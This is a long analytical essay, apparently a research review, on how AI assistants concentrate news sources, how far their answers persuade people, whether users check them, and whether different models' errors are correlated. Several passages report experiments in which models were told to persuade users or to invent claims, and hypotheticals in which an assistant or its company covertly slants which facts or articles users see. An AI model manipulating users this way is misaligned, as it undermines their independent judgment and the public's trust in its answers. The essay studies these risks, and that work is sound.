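| Citations of news outlets, by country | All visits to the same outlets | 1.2 to 2.1 times as concentrated |
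| News links in 100 sets of British answers | News visits in 2017 | Far more concentrated |
| Links in AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results | Fewer links to rare sites |
| Outlets behind answers about Latin America | The first ten search results | Narrower in English, mixed in local languages |
| All sites visited after a chat | All sites visited after a search | About the same |

Part of the gap between "3 to 8 times" and "1.2 to 2.1 times" comes from the different baselines. Total visits include direct visits to favorite sites, which are much more concentrated than visits from search in Nielsen's 2017 data. An assistant's sources therefore look more concentrated when compared with search alone than with all visits.

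The sources an assistant cites can also differ greatly from the ones people click on. Carragher cites an estimate that people open about one in twenty of the links that AI systems provide. An assistant could cite thirty newspapers equally often while nearly all the clicks went to the two that people recognize.

Browsing after a chat also includes sites the assistant never mentioned, so people's wider habits can keep that figure steady even if the assistant itself draws on a much narrower range of sources.

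An answer also has room for only a few links, which raises concentration even if the ranking of sources stays the same. Suppose people in nine towns ask about a local story. A national newspaper ranks first every time, and two local papers, different in each town, rank second and third. If a tool shows all three, the national paper gets a third of the links and the HHI is about 1,360, or 7.4 effective outlets. If it shows only the top two, the HHI is about 2,780, or 3.6 effective outlets. If it shows only the first, the national paper gets every link and the HHI is 10,000.

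Carragher acknowledges that some of the measured concentration may be unavoidable because an answer has limited space for sources. The concentration doesn't show that assistants are biased against small outlets. But the effect on a local paper is the same whether the assistant ranked it low or had no room to include it.

### Whether fewer but better sources is a loss

People in Agarwal and Sen's experiment averaged less than one click on an outside link per search, even with AI summaries hidden, so a long list of search results doesn't mean that people read many sources. An assistant that combines four pages may give one person more sources than she would have opened herself. But if everybody who asks gets the same four pages, the population as a whole relies on fewer sources than it did with search results, which made it easier for people to end up on different sites.

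The effect of relying on fewer sources depends partly on how good those sources are. Suppose 100 landlords look up the exemption for small landlords. If they use 20 websites that are each wrong one time in five, about 20 people will be misled. If an assistant sends them all to a better guide that is wrong one time in twenty, the average number misled falls to five. But while the guide usually misleads nobody, when it is wrong it misleads all 100, and no neighbor has read a different version that might reveal the mistake.

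For a question like the shop owner's, that may still be a good trade, because the law has a definite answer and the housing ministry is more likely to know it than twenty property blogs. But if she wants to know whether the law has made it harder for families to find a home, no single source is enough, however high its factual rating, because landlords, tenants and economists may all report accurate facts but choose different ones.

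So far the evidence that assistants use fewer sources is stronger than the evidence that they use better ones. Most comparisons suggest a narrower range of sources, with Latin American users the main exception, while Zhou and colleagues and Aral and colleagues disagree about source quality. Their ratings apply to whole outlets, not to answers, and an assistant can link to a reliable newspaper but misreport the article.

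The ratings also can't show when a small outlet is the only source for something. If only one local paper has covered how a town's housing office handles boiler complaints, a national paper with a higher rating can't replace it. Assistants may use the local paper's facts without sending it readers. If the paper then closes for lack of income, future answers will lack those facts too.

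## The argument that using many sources limits harm

The source diversity argument starts from the observation that people who use AI assistants also watch television, read newspapers and talk to friends, even though the assistants may draw on a narrow range of outlets. Researchers made a similar case about social media before they applied it to AI.

### From echo chambers to chatbots

An echo chamber is a setting where people encounter only ideas they already agree with. Several studies had found echo chambers on Twitter, but Dubois and Blank (2018), in *The echo chamber is overstated*, objected that Twitter is only one part of what its users read and watch. They used a January 2017 survey of 2,000 British internet users, which asked how often people turned to each of 12 media for political news. From the answers, they gave each person a media diversity score from 0 to 48. The survey also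 asked about five experiences that suggest someone is not in an echo chamber, such as reading something they disagreed with, looking for a second source online, or finding something that changed their opinion.

People with higher scores reported all five experiences more often, and the score predicted these experiences better than age, education or interest in politics did. Only about 8 percent of people both scored 10 or less and had no interest in politics. Dubois and Blank concluded that few people are likely to be in an echo chamber.

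This result comes partly from overlap between the survey questions. Someone who says she often uses newspapers and search engines for political news will probably also say that she confirms stories in newspapers and by searching, because both answers describe the same habit. The link was weakest for reading something one disagrees with, which overlaps least with the score (a standardized coefficient of 0.31, compared with 0.41 to 0.50 for the other four). People also tend to overestimate how often they come across opposing views. Google funded the survey, but according to the paper, the company did not see it before publication.

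Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, made a related argument about generative AI. They called fears of AI-made misinformation overblown, partly because most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would rarely see it. They focused on false material that people make with AI and then try to spread. They set aside the mistakes chatbots make when answering questions, saying only that they saw no clear route for such mistakes to spread and become a significant risk to society. That was a reasonable view in 2023, when far fewer people used ChatGPT. Now a mistake doesn't have to spread from person to person, because the assistant can give it to each of its users directly.

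Two of the three researchers, Simon and Altay, wrote about assistants in 2025 in *Don't Panic Yet*, which compares a chatbot's wrong answer to a wrong remark by a friend or colleague. People hear such remarks all the time and seldom change their politics because of them. They judge whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is reliable, and they come across other information by accident. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) shares this outlook and predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce.

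Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who use an assistant also draw on other sources.
2. Those sources do not share the assistant's errors.
3. People notice when their sources conflict, and adjust.
4. One assistant therefore moves people's beliefs only a little.
5. The harm to society is therefore small.

Whether other sources share an assistant's errors depends on how AI companies and newsrooms work, so answering that question requires different evidence. Even if other sources don't share those errors, the argument still depends on what people read, what they check and how easily they change their minds.

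### People with few other sources

The average assistant user does have other sources of news. The Pew Research Center found that fewer than 1 percent of Americans prefer to get news from chatbots. CJR, an American journalism magazine, reports that participants in one study used chatbots for an initial overview of a topic but still relied on authoritative outlets for deeper research.

The average hides the people most at risk. Dubois and Blank's 8 percent would be several million people in Britain, and is close to the share Kennedy and Prat found relying on at most one news source. Dubois and Blank suggest that some of the 8 percent learn from friends who follow the news. In the University of Oxford's *Social media and internet not cause of political polarisation (new research suggests)*, Dubois adds that people with so little interest in politics probably have little influence on others.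 That may be true of elections, but a wrong answer from an assistant can still harm the person who asked.

People can also use many sources overall but have only one on a particular question. A landlord might follow six news outlets, none of which mentioned the exemption for small landlords. If she asks an assistant about it and gets a wrong answer, nothing in those outlets can correct it.

People in some places also have fewer sources to check an assistant against. CJR describes research in which people asked Google about areas with little local journalism, for example about crime in a particular county. The AI Overviews for those areas were shorter and less specific, and relied heavily on large databases and aggregators. A resident who doubted the summary would have trouble finding a local reporter's account to compare it with.

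### Four newspapers and one assistant

Suppose a reader subscribes to four newspapers, and her city is considering a rent freeze. Over a month the four papers publish 40 articles about it, all of them accurate. Twenty are about tenants who could stay in their homes, and twenty are about landlords who would put off repairs or sell. She asks her assistant to pick eight, and it picks six about tenants and two about landlords, with at least one from each newspaper.

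A survey would record that she reads four newspapers, and she does read all four in the reporters' own words. She finds no errors or contradictions because there are none. But three quarters of the articles the assistant picks for her favor one side, although the newspapers were evenly balanced. Subscribing to a fifth newspaper wouldn't help if the assistant also picked its articles, but looking at one newspaper's own front page would.

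She would also have trouble noticing a slant. An assistant that picked eight of the 40 articles at random would favor one side by at least six to two about a quarter of the time, so one month's selection would not prove it was slanted. A year of similar selections would be strong evidence, but only to someone who knew what the assistant had left out.

Nobody has to intend this. The assistant might favor articles that are easier to summarize, and those might be human-interest stories about tenants. The company's settings also affect what people see. Aral and colleagues found that Google answered 1 percent of their Covid searches with AI in 2024 and more than 66 percent in 2025. They attribute the increase to a change of policy, which users did not choose.

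The thought experiment doesn't apply to someone who uses an assistant for work and reads newspapers separately, as most people still do. But it shows that the first premise needs a qualification, because other sources protect people from an assistant's choices only if the assistant doesn't choose what they see from those sources.

### Whether people check answers

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users. Most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by looking elsewhere or inspecting the sources. They checked selectively, which is sensible because a wrong answer about when to plant tomatoes does less harm than one about a drug.

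Warren and colleagues also tested whether labels help, in an experiment with 5,151 people. Participants saw a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and some also saw a confidence rating or information about sources. These additions slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Medical answers made people sceptical whatever the label. Four of the six researchers did the work at Meta, which has its own assistant, though the finding that labels do little does not favour the industry.

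Labels and links can even discourage checking. One woman interviewed for the same study took a high confidence rating to mean that the chatbot had already verified its answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, most interviewees in the United States and India treated the presence of sources as proof that an answer was accurate, and few opened the links every time. An assistant that cites several newspapers might therefore make a reader less likely to open any of them.

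People may describe their own habits too favorably, so it helps to observe them. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong, in a random pattern. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

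Many participants accepted wrong answers even though they could have searched the web in seconds. Some searched for every question and others for none. Whether they searched depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, and little on the answer they were given. This is a serious problem for the source diversity argument, because checking prevents harm only when people check the answers that are wrong. If half the public checks every answer and the other half checks none, half will miss any given mistake, however many good sources are available.

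Yazan and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot with a warm, friendly style and the rest a neutral one. When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the friendly one more often than the neutral one. Knowing more about how chatbots work made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, and helped them answer correctly when the chatbot misled them.

People probably check more when something is at stake than they did in the experiment. The questions were trivia, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror, and participants earned 10 pence for each one they answered. A landlord who might have to return a deposit has a better reason to check. The chatbot's answer also appeared whether or not participants had asked for it, which is closer to an AI search summary than to a conversation they chose to start.

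### When sources disagree

Looking something up doesn't guarantee a better answer. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but people who searched the web were not. Participants chose where to look, so the tools may not explain the difference. Some questions also had answers that were hard to establish. Suriname had the most forest per person when the experiment took place, but Guyana has since overtaken it, so a search could easily return pages with conflicting answers.

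Yazan and colleagues review other experiments that are also discouraging. In one series of five experiments, searching online made people 18 to 22 percent more likely to rate a false or misleading news article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to find unreliable pages. In a study of medical questions, web searches made people less likely to agree blindly with an AI system, but those with access to the system still did worse than those without it.

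Even someone who handles a conflict perfectly can end up with the wrong answer. Suppose the shop owner wants to know whether the new tenancy law applies to her, and has no idea either way. She knows from experience that her assistant is right about such questions 90 percent of the time and the landlords' association 80 percent of the time. The assistant's answer is yes and the association's is no. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the assistant is right is:

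(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

She should be less sure, but she should still go with the assistant's answer. If a lawyer who is also right 80 percent of the time agrees with the association, the chance that the assistant is right falls to 36 percent, and she should change her mind.

If the assistant improves until it is right 98 percent of the time, it still has a 75 percent chance of being right when the association and the lawyer both disagree with it. A better assistant makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake is harder for other sources to correct, because people have good reason to trust the assistant. People who check less as their trust grows may be acting reasonably, but the argument for source diversity still gets weaker.

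### How far a conversation moves people

The best evidence on how much an assistant can change beliefs comes from experiments in which researchers instruct an assistant to argue for a position. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from adults in Britain, using 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no such conversation.

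Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The table lists the main results, as reported in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, beside those from Britain.

| Experiment | Whose views | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Everyone, average version of the assistant | 9.4 points |
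| Hackenburg and colleagues | People who disagreed at first, average version | 15.2 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | People who disagreed at first, most persuasive version | 26.5 points |
| Lin and colleagues, in Science News | Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot | 2.3 points |
| Lin and colleagues, in Science News | Harris voters who talked to a pro-Trump chatbot | Almost 4 points |
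| Lin and colleagues, in Science News | Canadians and Poles who preferred another candidate | About 10 points |

These figures are points on a scale, not percentages of people who changed sides. A Harris voter whose support for Trump rises from 5 to 9 is still a Harris voter, and the American chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. The effects were smallest where opinions were most fixed. Most Americans had decided what they thought of Donald Trump long before 2024, but few people in Britain have strong views on all 707 issues. People may therefore be even easier to influence on questions where they have no opinion yet, such as who pays for a boiler.

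When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift caused by talking to GPT-4o remained. The effects among the 2,306 Americans were also weaker but still present after a month.

The assistant's most effective tactic was to supply a lot of information. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and only 62 percent of them were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. A reader who checked three of those claims at random would have roughly a three-in-four chance of finding at least one false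 one. Checking would therefore work well here, but few people would stop a conversation to look up even three claims.

When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying was not the reason for the effect. A company could therefore influence people by choosing which true facts its assistant presents, much as the assistant did with the four newspapers, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

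Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation with an AI 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg's British experiment is far larger and deserves more weight on this point. But its percentages imply that the written message also moved people, by about 7 points. That figure may be more relevant to Google, because people read its AI search summaries without talking to them.

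Later models may also be better at this than the ones in these experiments, which are from 2025 or earlier. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

### Paid experiments and ordinary life

In ordinary life, hardly anyone spends nine minutes discussing housing policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, though people could stop after two exchanges and most went on much longer. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That might have made them wary, so a hidden attempt could work better.

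Political campaigns usually have very little effect outside the laboratory. Simon and Altay cite a review of 40 field experiments in which the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choices in general elections was zero. In another study they cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. These results make it hard to believe that a few slanted answers from an AI assistant would transform an election.

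Tappin, who was also one of the lead researchers on the British experiment, sees attention as the main obstacle in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* A chatbot may be more persuasive than a video ad, but far more people will sit through 30 seconds of video than a ten-minute political argument. This is a strong objection to fears about campaign chatbots, but a weaker one to fears about ChatGPT or Gemini. People already open those assistants to get answers to their own questions, so the companies that run them don't have to buy users' attention.

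On the other hand, people mostly use an ordinary assistant for emails, recipes and code, which gives it few chances to influence their politics. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted by Science News, suggests it might still do so, for example by telling someone who asks what to make for dinner that a dish is Kamala Harris's favorite. The user wouldn't feel lobbied, but one such remark would presumably have a far smaller effect than nine minutes of argument.

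A few experiments have tested assistants with a hidden bias. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes biased answers from voice assistants and search engines as a powerful form of influence, and one of its experiments tested a simulated personal assistant on 1,138 eligible American voters. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* used an imitation of Amazon's Alexa and found that repeated exposure to similarly biased material can produce increasingly large shifts in voting preferences. Such an effect would be worrying in an assistant that people use every day. But these were simulations with online volunteers, and repetition can also fail, as it did with the 754 ads.

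Tappin argues more broadly that an assistant's effect depends on what people would have done without it. In one study he describes, people looked into American crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT, with an ordinary web search, or not at all. The ChatGPT and search groups both ended up with more accurate beliefs than the group that did no research, with no detectable difference between the two. A later British study with newer chatbots and more topics found the same. Compared with material written by scientific organizations, chatbots had mixed results and sometimes did worse. Even an imperfect assistant probably leaves people better informed if they would otherwise have guessed, but it may not if they would otherwise have read the World Health Organization's page.

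So a single assistant probably moves political beliefs only a little at present, at least in countries where people have firm loyalties. The evidence doesn't support the same conclusion about factual questions on which people have no opinion and no second source.

### Small shifts across many users

If each person's mistakes were random, they would mostly cancel out across a large population. Suppose an assistant adds a random error to each user's opinion, typically 10 points and equally likely to go in either direction. The average error across n users is then typically about 10/√n, or 0.0003 points for a billion users.

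A shift in the same direction for everyone doesn't shrink this way. If the assistant moves every user a tenth of a point toward one party, the average moves by a tenth of a point, whether there are ten users or a billion. That shift is about 300 times the remaining random error, although no individual user could notice it.

Whether it matters depends on how many people are close to changing sides. In a hypothetical election, 10 million voters each choose candidate A if they rate her above 50 on a 100-point scale. Half of them use the assistant, and each one-point band near the middle of the scale contains 1 percent of voters.

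| Shift toward A among users | Voters who change sides | Change in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 5,000 | 10,000 votes |
| 1 point | 50,000 | 100,000 votes |

A 51–49 result is a margin of 200,000 votes, so neither shift would reverse it. The second shift would reverse a 50.4–49.6 result, but the first would not. The harm is therefore small in most elections but decisive in a few. A lasting shift of a full point is a lot to expect from an assistant that isn't openly campaigning, since open campaigning moved American voters by only two to four points at first.

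Repeated conversations might produce a larger shift. Suppose a user has one slanted conversation a month that shifts her views by 1 point, and 40 percent of any shift remains a month later. The total shift just after each conversation would then approach 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + ..., or about 1.7 points. This assumes that the effects add up and keep fading at the same rate, which nobody has tested over a long period.

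Competition between assistants can cancel some of the effect. If one assistant with 60 percent of users moves them a point to the left, and another with 40 percent moves its users a point to the right, the average shift is a fifth of a point to the left. If both move their users the same way, the average shift is a full point. DiGiuseppe and Robison, two political scientists, cite research suggesting that AI models tend to lean left on American political issues. If so, their slants may add up more often than they cancel.

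Small shifts can matter in an election because they can change who wins. For most other questions, the harm falls on individuals and is easy to miss in an average. Suppose a billion people each ask an assistant one important question a week, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a serious loss that the person's next-best source would have prevented. The average user's risk is tiny, but 10,000 people a week are worse off. A fair assessment of the assistant would also count the people it saved from a worse source.

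### Whether rivals and critics would expose it

Simon and Altay expect that if companies slanted their assistants on purpose, "all but the subtlest attempts" would be discovered and lead to a public backlash, followed by action from regulators and courts. Rival companies, journalists and the party disadvantaged by a slant would all have strong reasons to publicize it.

Outsiders can detect quite small biases. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks an assistant about rent control and records whether the tenants' or the landlords' case comes first. By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 800 answers to have a good chance of detecting a 55–45 split, and about 20,000 for a 51–49 split. A university or a rival company could afford either. But she has to think of the right question first, and an even split isn't always the fair one. She also can't see how the assistant answers people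 whose earlier conversations it remembers.

Exposure then has to change what users believe. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that limits on rent increases improve the supply and quality of affordable housing. Some participants first read a general notice that AI systems can be biased, and others read that ChatGPT was biased against their own party. The strongest version of the party warning also described political donations by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Every participant then had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view.

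Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less. Warned participants also argued back more. The warning may have reduced ChatGPT's effect by somewhat more than 28 percent, because every group talked to ChatGPT and some of the 1.20-point drop might have happened without any conversation. Still, most of the effect remained even though participants had been told directly, minutes earlier, that the source was working against their side. The general notice protected people less than either of the warnings about their own party, which suggests that the small-print disclaimers chatbots already carry may offer little protection.

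The warnings were also accurate. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. When both parties can truthfully argue that the same assistant is biased against them, an ordinary user can't easily tell a real exposé from a routine accusation. In this experiment, the warnings made people less willing to accept arguments that most economists would endorse.

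Users would also have to leave the assistant, or at least start checking its answers. In the experiment with Bing, people noticed when researchers made its results worse, but most who had been using it carried on. The boycott of ChatGPT in March 2026 shows that a political controversy can drive some people away quickly, though ChatGPT's total use kept growing.

This argument assumes that critics are free to publish what they find. Simon, Altay and Mercier limit their argument to wealthy democracies with competitive media. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* identifies state control of AI development as one of the most likely ways AI could affect politics, because a government could build its preferred account of events into the models. Where that government also controls the newspapers and broadcasters, people may use many sources and still find none that contradicts the assistant.

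## Whether different assistants count as independent sources

If ChatGPT tells the shop owner something wrong about tenancy law, she can put the same question to Gemini and Claude. That helps her only if they don't make the same mistake. The source diversity argument depends on other sources not sharing an assistant's errors.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet explained how a group of fallible judges can be more reliable than any one of them. Suppose a shop owner asks three assistants yes-or-no questions about tenancy law and goes with the majority. If each assistant is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. A majority of nine such assistants would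 be right 98 percent of the time, and with more of them the figure would approach 100 percent.

The theorem assumes that each judge is right more than half the time. On questions that each assistant gets right 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 percent of the time. The theorem also assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. If all three assistants took their answers from the same landlords' guide, the majority would be right only as often as the guide.

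### Counting independent opinions

The correlation of errors, r, shows how far two assistants get the same questions wrong. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. If each is wrong a fraction p of the time, the chance that both are wrong is:

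p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each assistant is wrong on 20 percent of questions (p = 0.2) and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.6 (r = 0.6), both are wrong on 13.6 percent. In that case, when ChatGPT gives the shop owner a wrong answer, Gemini also gives her one 68 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if their mistakes were unrelated.

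Another formula, which comes from survey statistics, converts a group of n correlated sources into an effective number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three assistants with an r of 0.6 count as 3/2.2, or about 1.4, independent sources. Ten would count as about 1.6, and the count can't exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, no matter how many are added. The effective number of companies in a market, by contrast, depends only on market shares, so three companies with equal shares count as three even if their assistants make similar mistakes.

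The formula comes from averaging. If each source's error has variance σ², the average of n sources has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, while the average of m independent sources has σ²/m. Setting these equal and solving for m gives the effective number. It assumes that:

- every pair of sources has the same correlation;
- the sources are equally accurate, and the user gives them equal weight;
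- they have no constant bias in common.

The last assumption matters for slant. If three assistants all overstate every rent by 10 percent and their other errors are unrelated, r is zero and the formula gives three independent sources, even though their average is still 10 percent too high.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, which covers 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. People would probably also choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because question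 writers include tempting wrong answers.

Models seem to share errors in law too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, but someone who didn't know the law couldn't have told which one.

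Other researchers have measured correlations directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used questions that require rough numerical estimates, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images.

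| Study | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Spiro | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 15 | 0.60–0.69 | 1.4–1.6 |
| *Hidden Clones* | 17 | 0.53–0.67 | 2.9 |

The formula would give *Hidden Clones* no more than 1.8. Its higher figure comes from a method that doesn't assume equal correlations.

Spiro's correlation is probably too high for judging whether assistants are independent sources. It is based on the gap between each forecast and what happened. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but these come from earlier research.

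Kohli's result is stronger evidence that models tend to be wrong together. The majority answer of nine models was right 72 percent of the time, hardly more often than the best single model. It would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the models had made their mistakes independently, and differences in how hard the questions were explained little of the gap. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Panels of ten people had effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 on the same kinds of questions, but people also defined the right answers, which may make the panels look better than they are.

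### Better models and different brands

Kim and colleagues found that when models are wrong, the more accurate ones are more likely to give the same wrong answer, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. Errors in the answer key may explain part of this. When the key is wrong, accurate models that give the same correct answer are all marked wrong. Such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent mistakes than of a less accurate model's.

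Even if the pattern is real, better models can leave people better off overall, with fewer shared mistakes, while making a second opinion less useful. If two assistants improve from being wrong 20 percent of the time to 5 percent, while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.4 to 0.7, the share of questions that both get wrong falls from 10.4 to 3.6 percent. But the share of the first assistant's mistakes that the second gets right also falls, from 48 percent to less than 30 percent.

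Choosing another brand doesn't help much. Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair in Kohli's study, with a correlation of 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of 15 downloadable models on false claims, using each model's internal activity to judge which claims it accepted. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but the rates at which both models accepted the same false claim were closer, at 8.9 and 9.8 percent. With a second way of reading the models, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. How often two models share a mistake depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so the shop owner may gain more from a more accurate second assistant than from a more different one.

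Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 percent, more than twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a few wrong answer keys would produce the same pattern.

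Still, some differences between models are useful. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their diversity with other equally capable groups. When each group answered by majority vote, the diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests, though the difference was less than 2 answers in 100 on eight of them.

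### Similar answers to open questions

Many questions, such as what a city should do about rents, have no single right answer. Assistants can all raise the same few points about these questions, even though they can't all be wrong in the usual sense.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

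The scores are less striking than they look. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used answers to unrelated requests as its baseline, and these naturally score close to zero. When they compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, the typical score was about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Neither study collected answers from people, which might also be repetitive.

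Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the test about time with 15 newer models, and a river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. Time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics. Changing the instructions to the models produced more variety, so a person may well get less obvious arguments from an assistant, but only if she knows to ask for them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) similarly found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

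### Why the mistakes are shared

Companies train their models on much of the same public internet. If most websites repeat a bad summary of the tenancy law, every model learns it. The web also contains more and more text that models wrote, so one model's mistake can end up in another's training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest both shared data and machine-written text as possible reasons for the similarity they found.

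After this first stage, companies train their models further, partly on people's ratings of sample answers. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) argues that this rewards answers close to the middle of the raters' preferences. *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that studies most consistently name this later training as the main reason models' answers become less varied. Some of this narrowing is desirable because it removes abuse and errors.

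Web search can add to the mistakes that assistants share. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots from four companies on 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. Finding the wrong page, or no useful page, caused more than 70 percent of the errors. Accuracy was 79 percent in Hindi and 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. For example, one Hindi article put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but a chatbot answered from English-language pages that put it at 10 to 12 percent. Chatbots from all four companies made similar substitutions. The researchers suspect a common weakness in how search systems handle Hindi.

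Few companies have a large index of the web, so assistants may come to depend on the same indexes. The American court order that lets AI companies apply for Google's search results could increase competition between assistants but also make their sources more alike.

No one has worked out how much each cause contributes, and the companies keep most details of their training secret.

### Different pages, same answer

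Assistants seem much more independent when judged by the sources they cite. Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They measured overlap between each pair of systems by dividing the number of pages both returned by the number either returned. They also ran 100 of the queries twice on the same system.

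| Comparison | Overlap in pages |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary results | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary results | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary results, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

Each system returned about nine pages per query, and AI Overviews and Gemini typically had fewer than two in common, even though Google runs both. Part of the difference is chance, since Gemini's pages vary even when the same question is repeated. Low overlap also occurs in ordinary search. Google's results had even less in common with Bing's, by a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list.

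But different pages aren't always independent. Two articles from the same newspaper count as no overlap here, and different assistants do tend to favor the same outlets. Different outlets may also repeat one original. Suppose the housing ministry publishes a press release that leaves out the exemption for small landlords, and a law firm and a property website each rewrite it. ChatGPT cites the law firm and Gemini cites the property website. The shop owner sees two assistants citing two sources, but they all repeat the same omission. An assistant can also retrieve a new page and still write the standard explanation it learned in training.

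The chatbots in the BBC test relied on quite different sets of sources, yet made similar mistakes in Hindi. Counting shared pages therefore can't show whether assistants are independent, so researchers have to compare the claims in the answers.

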